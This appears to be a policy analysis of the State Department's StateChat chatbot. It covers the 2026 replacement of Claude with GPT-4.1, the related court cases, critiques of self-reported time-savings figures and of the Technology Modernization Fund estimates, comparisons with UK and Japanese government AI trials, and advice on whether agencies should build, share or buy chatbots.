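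Custom assistants have the same problem, and the people who maintain them have less expert help. Suppose a consular officer has saved instructions for turning interview notes into a nine-field form. When the notes didn't cover a field, the old model wrote "not discussed", but the new one might leave the field out. The form would still look complete at a glance. To catch the change, the officer would need to run some old notes through the assistant and compare the results, and a deadline of five working days leaves little time for that if she is also interviewing visa applicants.

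Regression tests, one of the department's usual tests for major releases of StateChat, are particularly useful when the model is replaced. The Pentagon's practice with Claude is an example of careful replacement. According to the court's order, cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They gave it prompts that resembled real work, then compared its behavior with model baselines and human responses.

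Such a comparison takes time. Suppose 4 percent of the old model's answers contain a serious error, and testers want an 80 percent chance of noticing if the new model makes such errors twice as often. They would need to check about 550 answers from each model. At five minutes an answer, that is about 92 hours of work, more than two people can do in a working week. The spokesperson's statement did not mention testing. The department may have tested GPT-4.1 months earlier, but if it did not, its users were the first to see how the models compared.

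Users may not have known they were testing anything. The department sent a memo, but to someone who missed it, StateChat would have looked the same as the week before and perhaps given a worse answer to the same question. The interface could prevent this confusion by showing the model's name and knowledge cutoff date next to every answer.

An agency can usually give advance notice of a model change. The court found that a deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one, so an agency with a fixed version can choose when to switch. In an ordinary replacement, it could offer both models for a month and let people move their assistants when they have time. The State Department gave up that option when it removed Claude immediately.

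The time adds up even if each person loses little. If 10,000 regular users each spent an hour adjusting their prompts and checking unfamiliar answers, the switch would have taken about five years of one person's working time, which would not appear in the bill for the new model.

Other agencies had more or less trouble depending on how they had used Claude. The General Services Administration suspended the Anthropic models on USAi, its own platform, on the day of the directive. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees the following Monday to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon had Claude in its classified networks and its contractors' products. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that the department had completed roughly two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reported.

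### In the courts

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily barred the agencies in the case from enforcing the president's directive or any action they had taken in response to it. The injunction came 20 days after the State Department's deadline for custom assistants. Staff had already done most of the work of switching from Claude and would have had to repeat it to switch back.

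On August 27, the same court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, and that Anthropic had no technical means of accessing a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. According to MeriTalk, the ruling also went against the final orders that ended the use of Anthropic's products at eight other agencies, including the State Department. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

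On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington took a different view in a separate case. It ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep its designation of Anthropic under another law, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse national security work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The decision concerns Defense Department work, so it does not directly stop the State Department from using Claude.

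The government also acted inconsistently. The August order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. An agency planning its purchases in 2026 therefore could not tell from the directive alone which models it could use by the end of the year.

It is unclear which model StateChat uses now. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW described the chatbot's growth without naming its model. The phrase "for now" in the March memo suggests that the department meant to replace GPT-4.1 before long, and it had probably done so by October. It could have chosen a newer OpenAI model, another company's model or even Claude again.

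### Dependence on suppliers

The playbook came out four months after the switch. Its advice on a shared platform and the department's use of regression tests are relevant, but the StratML rendition of the first three phases contains no guidance on replacing a model or on how many suppliers an agency should keep ready. Nextgov's article on the playbook does not cover the subject either. The later phases would be a natural place for this guidance, because a chatbot that lasts several years will probably go through several models, with or without a political dispute.

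The State Department did have some protection. According to its playbook, it worked with four major AI laboratories, and its staff also had Google's Gemini in a separate workspace, FAN.gov. A press officer who disliked StateChat's new answers could have tried Gemini for work that FAN.gov's rules allowed.

Changing the platform would be much harder than changing the model. In 2025, the department described Palantir as the only suitable supplier. To leave Palantir, it would have to rebuild many of its data connections, permissions and tests and repeat part of its security review, which would delay the platform's other projects. A platform that makes models easy to exchange leaves an agency less dependent on model developers, but it can make the agency more dependent on the platform's supplier.

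In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, telling agencies to protect themselves against being locked in to one AI supplier, including through contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. The rules apply to new purchases from around October 2025 and to later renewals, so some of StateChat's older contracts may have lacked such terms when the directive came.

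Those terms would help more with Palantir than they would have with Claude. The department already held its own documents in March and did not need Anthropic's permission to send them to another model. The instructions its developers and staff had tuned to Claude were harder to carry over, and no supplier can guarantee that these will work on a competitor's product.

An agency can prepare for that part itself by keeping a list of every assistant and application and the model each one uses, along with a few hundred test questions and good answers. Twice a year, it could move a small group of volunteers to the reserve model for a day to see what stops working.

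## How much time does StateChat save?

StateChat probably saves its regular users some time, but the published figures rest largely on the users' own estimates. Respondents to a 2025 State Department survey reported saving an average of 1.6 hours per week per task. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for the chatbot, puts the average at 2 hours a week. It also projects that StateChat will save nearly 2 million hours in 2026, worth $94 million.

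### The 2025 survey

The department ran its survey from August 26 to September 26, 2025, about a year after it opened StateChat to all staff. According to Smith, 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 answered enough of it for the department to analyze. Of the regular users, 90 percent said StateChat saved them time. The department also reported that 96 percent would recommend it.

Smith does not say how the department defined a "regular user". It could mean someone who opens the chatbot every day or once a month. A stricter definition would make the 90 percent less surprising, since people who use a tool every day usually find it helpful. An employee who gave up after two bad answers might not count as a regular user.

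The meaning of "per task" is also unclear, and it affects the result more. If 1.6 hours is the weekly saving on one kind of work, such as drafting emails, then someone who uses StateChat for four kinds of work saves 6.4 hours, most of a working day. The TMF's average of 2 hours a week suggests a much smaller total. The fund probably used the same survey, since it reports the same 96 percent for recommendations. At 1.6 hours per task, its average works out to 1.25 tasks per user, which is low for a tool that drafts, translates and summarizes. The fund may have calculated its average differently.

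Respondents were also almost certainly judging an earlier model than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4.1. The survey closed around the time Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which the department later used for StateChat and then replaced with GPT-4.1.

### Why some regular users saved nothing

Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the time they spent checking them, and StateChat's weak connections to the systems they already used. In a 2025 survey by the General Services Administration, its employees made similar complaints about the agency's own chatbot. Fifty-two percent named poor integration with their existing work as a drawback, and a third named inaccurate content as a barrier to using the chatbot more.

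The time staff spend checking StateChat's output complicates any estimate of how much time it saves. Suppose a press officer needs 30 minutes to summarize a long article. StateChat produces a summary in one minute, and she spends 25 minutes comparing it with the original, so she saves four minutes. A colleague who sends the summary without reading the article saves 29 minutes. A survey that measures only time would record the larger saving for the colleague without showing that he skipped the check.

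Some of the users who saved no time presumably benefited in other ways, since they still used StateChat regularly. If the 90 percent and the 96 percent refer to the same group, at least 6 percent of regular users would recommend StateChat even though it saved them no time. Perhaps it improved their writing or made dull work less tiring.

### Who answered

The department said that statistical inference was not appropriate because employees chose whether to take part. If it had drawn 2,706 regular users at random and all of them had answered, the 90 percent would be accurate to within about one percentage point. That margin can't be calculated for volunteers because nobody knows how likely each user was to take part, and collecting more volunteers doesn't fix this. A random sample of 400 people would have a wider margin of error, about three points, but it would be much better evidence if most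 of them replied.

StateChat had 45,000 to 50,000 users at the time, so the respondents were 5 or 6 percent of them. Only about 2,400 people reported saving time, and they may not all have been regular users. The other 40,000 or more users could have had different experiences.

GSA's evaluation gives an idea of how much survey respondents can differ from the staff as a whole. It used logs for the whole agency and a voluntary survey with 281 respondents. Daily users made up 2 percent of the staff but 14 percent of the respondents. About 65 percent of the staff had never used the chatbot, compared with 26 percent of the respondents. Growing use may explain some of this gap, since the logs end on April 25 and the survey began on May 5, but ten days is a short time for so large a change.

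A mismatch like this can distort an average even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose daily users save three hours a week, weekly users one hour, and people who have only tried the chatbot six minutes. The average saving would be about 55 minutes a week among the users who answered GSA's survey, but about 30 among all the users in the logs.

The State Department avoided part of this problem by reporting its 90 percent figure only for regular users. But the most enthusiastic of them were probably the most likely to respond. Another 994 people began the survey without giving usable answers, and some may have stopped because they had barely used StateChat. Angry users also tend to answer surveys, which would lower the figure, but probably not by enough to offset these effects.

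### Estimating hours from memory

An employee reporting her weekly time savings has to remember how often she did a task and how long it took with StateChat, then estimate how long it would have taken without it, which she never observed. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, considers people's difficulty with complex quantitative questions the most severe problem with such surveys. It still runs them because they are cheap and can address some questions that would otherwise be very hard to study.

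METR's best-known experiment shows how wrong such estimates can be. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced software developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, yet the developers thought the tools had made them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

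Diplomats would not necessarily make the same mistake. The developers were working on code they knew well, so an assistant could help them less. A consular officer who can't read Portuguese knows that a translation of a ten-page police report saved her time, but she would find it harder to judge the saving on an email she could have written herself in six minutes. Employees were also answering questions from the department that had built StateChat and spent a year promoting it, which may have encouraged generous answers. Some people forget dozens of small savings and so underestimate the total, but overestimates seem more likely.

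The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

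METR considers even these results unreliable. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the largest savings. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Bowley wrote his post to correct claims that the follow-up had found an 18 percent productivity boost.

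Self-selection therefore worked in the opposite direction from its likely effect in StateChat's survey. People who love an AI tool have good reason to praise it in a survey and to avoid an experiment that takes it away.

### The Technology Modernization Fund's figures

The Technology Modernization Fund gives three estimates of time saved, which differ more than they first appear to because they are in different units. This table converts them to the same units, using the fund's count of 62,000 users and a 52-week year.

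| Estimate | Hours per week | Hours per year | Hours per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user saves the average of 2 hours a week | 124,000 | 6.4 million | 2.0 |
| Projection for 2026 | 38,000 | Nearly 2 million | 0.6 |
| Total for the top uses | 20,000 | 1.04 million | 0.3 |

If all 62,000 users saved two hours a week, the annual total would be more than three times the fund's projection, so the two-hour average can't apply to everyone the fund counts as a user. It most likely describes survey respondents or regular users. About 19,000 people saving two hours a week would produce the projected total.

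The gap between the 20,000 hours a week and the projected 38,000 is harder to explain. The 20,000 covers only the top uses, so other uses may make up the difference, but they would have to save about 18,000 hours a week. Growth in users could also explain part of the gap. If the 20,000 figure dates from the 2025 survey and savings rose in line with the number of users, the total would be about 26,000 hours a week by June 2026. The fund could clear up most of this by publishing the date of the data and the number of people behind each estimate.

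The projection seems plausible. Two million hours is about what 960 full-time employees work in a year, or 1.2 percent of the working time of a workforce of 80,000. The 2-hour average is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, and an article in The Foreign Service Journal cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which AI users reported saving 5.4 percent of their time. StateChat users thus seem to report about the same benefit as AI users in other jobs.

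### What the hours are worth

The fund's $94 million works out to $47 an hour, or about $98,000 for a year of full-time work. That is a cautious rate compared with other government estimates. The department claimed savings worth about $78 an hour for its earlier campaign to extract data from its leases. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimated that using its chatbot to analyze 4,500 quarterly grant reports saved 5,500 hours and $500,000, or about $91 an hour. At that rate, StateChat's 2 million hours would be worth about $182 million. The hours are more informative than the dollar value, because the choice of rate can nearly double the dollar value.

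The department pays its diplomats the same salary whether or not StateChat drafts their emails, so saving time saves money only if the department can cut overtime, hire fewer contractors or leave a vacancy unfilled. Otherwise the benefit depends on what people do with the time. The fund says that teams now spend more time on analysis and on building relationships, but it gives no figures. Two hours a week might come as 24 separate periods of five minutes, which would be hard to use for longer tasks such as meeting an opposition leader.

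The $94 million for a single year is about five times the TMF's $18.2 million, but the TMF's money was only part of StateChat's cost. The department also paid for models and computing each year, and for the salaries of the StateChat team and of staff in the offices that helped it.

The rollout also took up employees' time. The department trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI. If each spent two hours on it, the training took about 110,000 hours, worth about $5 million at the fund's own rate. Staff also spent time adjusting to a new model in March 2026, and some will have spent time fixing mistakes caused by bad answers.

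The comparison overstates StateChat's cost by including the whole $18.2 million, because the money also helped build a platform that other applications use. But it also counts time that staff might have saved without StateChat. Some of them could have used Gemini in the department's Google workspace. If an employee saves two hours a week with StateChat and would have saved an hour and a half with Gemini, StateChat adds only half an hour. But if she uses StateChat for sensitive material that she couldn't have put into another tool, all the time she saves on that material is due to StateChat.

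Even so, StateChat could be worthwhile if it saved fewer than 2 million hours. At $47 an hour, saving about 390,000 hours, or seven minutes a week for each user over one year, would cover the TMF investment. If the other costs came to $20 million a year, StateChat would need to save about 810,000 hours in its first year to cover both. It could still pay for itself if the fund's projection is double the actual savings, as long as people put most of the saved time to good use.

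### The British Copilot trials

British evaluators have studied a similar tool in more detail. From September 30 to December 31, 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 employees licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. The participants included the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Britain's counterpart to the State Department. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which is about 2.2 hours in a five-day week.

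The Department for Work and Pensions, which administers welfare benefits and pensions, found a smaller saving in a six-month trial with 3,549 staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) describes a survey of 1,716 Copilot users, a second survey for comparison, and statistical models used to estimate the effect. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, or about 1.6 hours a week. The comparison makes this design somewhat stronger than StateChat's survey. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026) lists the trial's main limitations: the department did not assign licenses at random, it relied on what staff reported, and it had no data from before the trial. Statistical models can adjust for employees' grade or age, but adjusting for how much they wanted Copilot is much harder.

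Japan's Digital Agency estimated a similar saving for its own government chatbot, about 1.83 hours a week per user, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). Estimates from three governments therefore fall between 1.6 and 2.2 hours. Such tools may save roughly that much, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because surveys that share a method also share its errors. Office workers anywhere may settle on something like 20 minutes a day when asked how much time a popular tool saves them.

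The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the most useful British study for judging StateChat, though it is one of the smallest. The department gave about 70 percent of its 1,000 Copilot licenses to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, then asked license holders to keep a diary for one week. For each use of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. The second number is still a guess, but it is about one task that day rather than a typical week.

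The analysts also counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the employee threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. This adjustment can turn an apparent saving into a loss. For example, if an employee does five tasks that each take 40 minutes with Copilot and would have taken 60 without it, she has saved 100 minutes on a simple count. But if she discarded one result and did another task only because she had Copilot, she saved 60 minutes on three tasks and lost 80 on the other two, for a net loss of 20 minutes.

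Some of the extra tasks are still worth doing. An embassy might use StateChat to translate a local newspaper that nobody there had time to translate before, and learn something from it. But the translation shouldn't be counted as time saved. METR's May survey handles this problem by asking separate questions about the speed of work and the value of what people produce.

After these adjustments, the Department for Business and Trade found small time savings for most uses. Copilot saved the most time on written work, while scheduling and making images took longer with it. Many participants said in interviews that they had noticed savings, but the analysts found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either, though this is weak evidence against a benefit because it comes from only six people, who could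 easily have missed a coworker saving 20 minutes.

Among Copilot license holders who returned diaries, volunteers were not significantly more satisfied than staff whom the analysts had picked at random. This slightly reduces the concern that self-selection skewed StateChat's survey. But only 32 percent of license holders returned a diary, and randomly chosen employees who ignored Copilot may well have ignored the diary too.

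The evaluation also found benefits besides saved time. Neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied than others, and some speakers of English as a second language reported gains in wellbeing and technical skills. Measuring only time saved could therefore miss much of how StateChat helps the State Department's local staff abroad.

### A study that would settle the question

The playbook advises agencies to measure impact through surveys and focus groups, according to Nextgov. These are good ways to learn why people find a tool frustrating, but both depend on memory. The department could add a timed experiment within the six to eight weeks that the playbook allows for impact assessment:

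1. Choose 200 employees at random from Washington and the embassies, including people who rarely open StateChat.
2. Give each of them four standard tasks, such as summarizing a set of cables, translating a police report, finding a rule in the Foreign Affairs Manual and drafting a cable from meeting notes. A random draw decides which two they do with StateChat. They keep their other usual tools throughout.
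3. Stop the clock when the work is ready to send, so that the time includes checking and corrections.
4. Have experienced officers grade the results without knowing which ones involved StateChat.
5. Use StateChat's logs and short diaries from a second random sample to estimate how often staff do each task, how often they discard the answer, and how often they would not otherwise have done the work.

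This would produce 800 timed tasks, half of them with StateChat. If a task takes an hour on average and most times fall within half an hour of that, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true saving of six minutes. It would use around 800 hours of staff time, worth less than $40,000 at the fund's rate. Grading the work matters as much as timing it, because some of METR's developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. Participants would also have less reason to refuse than METR's developers did, since they would give up StateChat for about two hours rather than for half of their work.

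Standard tasks can't show what people do with the time they save. To learn that, the department would need to observe ordinary work over several months. It can't easily take StateChat away from anyone now, but it could vary how much help people get with it. For example, it could offer intensive coaching to a randomly chosen half of its roughly 270 posts, and offer the rest the same coaching six months later. In the meantime, it would compare the two groups' overtime, backlogs and the time between a meeting and the cable about it.

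Suppose the coaching raised the share of regular users by 20 percentage points, and average overtime at those posts fell by six minutes per employee per week. Since only one employee in five became a regular user, each new regular user would have saved about 30 minutes of overtime a week. This calculation assumes that the coaching reduced overtime only by increasing regular use of StateChat. If the trainers also taught people to write shorter emails, for example, some of the savings could have come from that instead.

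## Can other agencies follow the playbook?

A large agency that handles sensitive information could follow most of the State Department's playbook if it can find the money and the specialists. A smaller agency would probably do better with a shared government service or a commercial product. It could still use the playbook's advice on testing, training and feedback, which applies no matter who built the chatbot.

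### Other federal guidance

The Department of Homeland Security released its own generative AI playbook on January 7, 2025, two weeks before the change of administration. DHS (2025) addressed it to federal, state, and local officials and based it on three pilots, which tested AI for developing investigative leads, helping local governments plan for disasters, and training immigration officers. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) lists the pilots' hosts as Homeland Security Investigations, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services.

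DHS advises officials to start with uses that serve their agency's mission, win support from leaders and other offices, and use the tools and infrastructure they already have. It also gives advice on safe use, measuring success, training and hiring, and getting feedback from users. Most of this overlaps with the State Department's advice. The main difference is that DHS tested AI on three narrow jobs, while State gave one general tool to its whole workforce. An agency will probably learn more from State if it wants a chatbot for all its staff, and more from DHS if it has a narrow job in mind, such as a police department that wants to search old case reports.

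The General Services Administration (GSA) publishes a more basic document, the *AI Guide for Government*. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on generative AI at federal agencies, the guide explains key terms, what AI can and cannot do, how agencies might use it, and how they can build an AI workforce. A manager who has never run an AI project could read it before either playbook.

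State's main addition to this guidance is detail about a single large rollout. It gives a suggested length for each of seven phases, user counts at several points, sample documents, and an account of a yearlong security review. But readers can't tell from a single case which steps mattered. For example, StateChat might have spread just as far without user votes on new features. With DHS's three pilots, readers can at least look for what the pilots had in common.

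All three guides are voluntary. The binding rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum required each agency to name a chief AI officer and adopt a policy on generative AI, and required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

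Before deploying a high-impact use, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team has to review. After that it must monitor the AI, train the people who operate it, keep humans in charge, and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal and let users and the public comment. If a use does not meet the minimum requirements and has no waiver, the agency has to stop it.

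The definition depends on what people do with the AI, so it is awkward to apply to a general chatbot. OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. The rule clearly doesn't cover a consular officer who uses StateChat to polish an email, but it may cover her if she then uses it to translate a police report and decides from the translation whether to visit a jailed American that day. OMB also presumes that AI used to determine pay or promotion is high-impact. State's plan to have StateChat propose members of promotion panels is a borderline case, since people on the panels still rank the candidates.

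An agency following the playbook would have done much of the required testing by the time it launched. It would still need to work out which uses are high-impact and finish the assessments for those. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in size and length and the chief AI officer certifies them. Participants should also be able to opt out where possible. A beta test with volunteers could qualify, although 8,000 people may be too many to count as limited. The exemption would end at launch, so the agency should complete the assessments during the beta. Changing the model later, as State did in March 2026, could also require a new assessment if it meaningfully altered the tool's effects.

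The same memorandum could help agencies get more from State than the playbook offers. OMB tells agencies to share custom AI code, with exceptions for security and contracts, and to reuse existing assessments of AI performance. Another agency could ask State for the code behind StateChat's interface and for its unpublished test results. Asking would take little effort, though State might refuse some of the request on security grounds.

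### Build, share or buy

State built a platform, as the Energy Department did with Joulix. Agencies can also use a platform that GSA runs for the whole government, or buy a finished product from an AI company. The table shows how the work is divided in each case.

| Route | Current examples | Who runs the system | What the agency still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a platform | State's enterprise AI platform, Energy's Joulix | The agency, usually with contractors | Nearly everything, including security approval and maintenance |
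| Use a shared service | USAi | GSA | Pay fees, set rules, train staff, arrange any links to its own data |
| Buy a product | The Pentagon's ChatGPT, OneGov deals | Mostly the supplier | Approve the product, manage the contract, set rules, train staff |

GSA's shared service, USAi, grew out of an internal chatbot. According to U.S. Digital Corps' *GSA accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, early prototypes showed that employees wanted both a chat tool and API access for their own software, while managers wanted to see how much their staff used AI. GSA launched USAi in 2025, offering other agencies free chat, code generation and document summaries.

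By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using GSA's AI evaluation platform. MeriTalk reported that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk but gives the number as 16. The figure came from a conference talk, so someone may have misheard "sixteen" as "sixty," or the reverse.

USAi is no longer free, as Will (2026) reported at the beginning of September in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. According to Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, a GSA official said in October that agencies are paying for GSA to handle the purchasing and testing, and that GSA aims to pass on the discounts it negotiates with suppliers. For an agency with only two people to spare for AI, GSA's purchasing and testing may be worth more than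 the software.

The Pentagon took the commercial route when it added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work in August 2026. Civilian agencies can buy through OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates one price for the whole government. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*, reported that GSA had extended some of these deals and was working on new ones. The actual savings are probably smaller than the headline figure if GSA measured them against list prices, which large buyers rarely pay.

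The terms changed quickly in the fall. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that OpenAI had replaced its flat fee with a price based on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Robles also reported that deals with Anthropic and Google were due to expire at the end of September. The OpenAI agreement lasts 27 months, according to Jamison (2026) in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*. In late October, GSA announced a 40 percent discount on use of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. GSA had suspended the same company's models on USAi eight months earlier.

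### Reasons to build

The best reason for an agency to build its own system is to let staff use AI with sensitive data. In 2025, GAO found that GSA and DHS allowed staff to use commercial generative AI only with public information. Under such a rule, an employee can ask a chatbot to explain a published regulation but not to summarize a nonpublic complaint. State wanted its staff to use AI with cables and internal reports, and its own secured system made that possible.

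An agency can also put a commercial product through a strict security review. The important questions are where the data goes, who can see it and what the approval covers. State relies on Palantir's software and other companies' models, so "building" mostly meant assembling commercial parts inside a system it controlled. An agency should therefore check whether a finished product already has the approval it needs before assembling its own.

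A platform also lets an agency switch models, as State did within days in March 2026. An agency that buys only ChatGPT would have to move its staff to a different product if it lost access to OpenAI. But a shared service can also offer several models, and it spares each agency the work of keeping a backup ready. However, GSA decides which models to offer, so when it suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, every agency on the service lost them at once.

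An in-house chatbot's links to internal systems are its hardest advantage for a finished product to match. A chatbot is much more useful when it can search an agency's own rules and old files, and the agency's programmers know where these are and who may read them. But building in-house doesn't guarantee good links. According to Smith, complaints from regular StateChat users who saved no time included weak integration with existing systems. An agency could also buy a chatbot and have its own programmers build the two or three connections that staff need most.

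### Reasons to buy

Buying is usually faster, because the software already exists. An agency that wants help with public documents could start a trial without hiring developers. More than half of the 12 agencies GAO studied mainly bought their generative AI, but some still faced delays. GSA, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported waiting for commercial products to obtain FedRAMP authorization. Buying is quickest when another agency has already put the product through that process.

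Cost is the second attraction, particularly for an agency that doesn't know how many people will use the tool. With no minimum purchase, it can stop after a month and owe little. The risk is that a usage-based bill grows as people use the tool more. If use rises by two-thirds, an agency with a 40 percent discount pays as much as it would have paid at full price before the increase. AI agents could push use up quickly, because they may call a model many times to finish one task. Building a platform doesn't remove this problem, since State also has to pay for its models, but an agency that controls its own platform can send simple requests to a cheaper model.

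Prices can also change before an agency finishes preparing. The OpenAI agreement should last until about December 2028. An agency that began State's recommended two to three years of groundwork when the agreement was announced would finish between September 2028 and September 2029. It would have little or no time to test the chatbot at the price it had planned for.

Commercial suppliers can also offer newer models. StateChat users had to work with an aging model after the switch in March, while a company selling its own chatbot has a strong reason to keep it current. Since a new model may behave differently, an agency should ask for advance notice of changes and the right to keep the old version for a while. Notice would also make it easier for agencies to keep testing the AI they buy, including under real conditions, as OMB encourages.

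Most agencies mix the two approaches. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave this information. Among uses not yet deployed, in-house work and contracting were about even. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need outside help to deploy them. The second explanation would make State's experience especially relevant, since most of the playbook describes getting from a prototype to 62,000 users.

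### How many agencies are in a similar position

Many agencies have reason to read the playbook. At the 11 agencies whose inventories GAO reviewed, reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. For 56 percent of the generative AI uses, agencies were still defining a need or buying or developing the software. About 61 percent involved internal support, such as improving written communications and finding information. State's employees mainly use StateChat for the same kinds of tasks.

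The total across government has grown since then, but sources disagree about how fast. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, up 69 percent from 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported 3,611, up 105 percent. The growth rates differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Global Government Forum used 1,757, while FedScoop's total of 2,133 produces the lower rate. The lower rate is probably more accurate if 1,757 was an early, incomplete count.

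These numbers depend on how agencies report AI as well as how much they use it. According to Brookings, some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI and others did not. One agency might also report a chatbot with 60,000 users as a single use, while another reports 20 small experiments as 20 uses. The inventories show widespread interest in AI, but they are a poor guide to how much work agencies do with it.

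### What State had that others may lack

GAO's list of obstacles suggests that State had an advantage in technical resources and funding. Officials at eight of the 12 agencies reported trouble getting technical resources such as computing power, and officials at seven reported trouble with funding. State was in neither group, and a likely reason is the $18.2 million it received from the Technology Modernization Fund, which paid for infrastructure and specialist staff.

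Few agencies can expect the same help. Brookings puts the total from the fund's call for AI projects at $51 million, so State received more than a third of it. Applicants must produce extensive documents and a detailed multiyear plan, and uncertainty about repayment may deter some. The fund's authority to spend also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it. An agency with a good project should apply, but it would be unwise to make the rest of its plan depend on winning.

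An agency's size matters for the same reason. State spread its costs over a workforce of about 80,000, but a small agency would have to do much of the same work to build a secure platform. The strictest security level has 370 controls, regardless of how many people use the system.

If an agency with 5,000 employees built a platform for a quarter of what the fund gave State, and 78 percent of its staff used it, the initial cost would be about $1,200 per user, compared with $290 at State. The fund values an hour of staff time at $47, so each user would have to save about half an hour a week for a year to cover that cost, compared with seven minutes a week at State. The smaller agency might still save more than it spent, but it would have much less room for error, and it would also have to pay for models and staff every year.

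Only 13 of the 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories that Brookings studied had more than 15,000 employees. Those 13 reported an average of 211 AI uses, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at agencies with fewer than 1,000 people. A small agency may have less need for AI, but it also has fewer people to try it. If it copied State's alpha test, the 150 testers could be a fifth of its staff. It would do better with 15 or 20 testers and a product that someone else has already checked for basic faults.

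State was one of six agencies that told GAO they had trouble attracting and developing people with AI skills, and one of ten whose officials thought existing federal policy might hinder generative AI. It still built StateChat, which should encourage other agencies. But State could draw on federal fellowship programs, and some sources of technical talent have since shrunk. Brookings describes cuts to the U.S. Digital Service and the closure of 18F, a technology team at GSA. Brookings also found only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. A newer program, the U.S. Tech Force, brings in technologists for two years, which is less time than the playbook suggests for groundwork and alpha testing combined.

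An agency can make up for a lack of earlier projects more easily than a lack of money or staff. State had run twelve campaigns before StateChat, but another agency doesn't need that many. It could learn from two or three small pilots how long its privacy office takes to answer and which of its records are machine-readable. An agency on USAi can also run experiments without building a platform first. MeriTalk quoted GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, calling USAi a "safe, secure sandbox" for projects that might otherwise stall after a first pilot.

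The playbook's timetable also needs adjusting. State tested its own alpha version for several weeks, but it recommends four to six months for the alpha phase, including time to assemble a team and build the prototype. That estimate is reasonable for an agency starting from scratch. State had probably begun work on the chatbot a year before the alpha test, and it already knew which employees would make good testers. An agency that buys a finished product could skip most of the building and complete an alpha test in a few weeks.

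Completing all seven phases in order could take too long to keep up with the technology. Brookings warns that an AI pilot may be obsolete before it reaches many people. An agency that spends three years on strategy, hiring and data could easily choose a design that no longer makes sense. It would be safer to introduce a small tool during this groundwork and let the strategy change as staff learn what they need.

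### Problems after release

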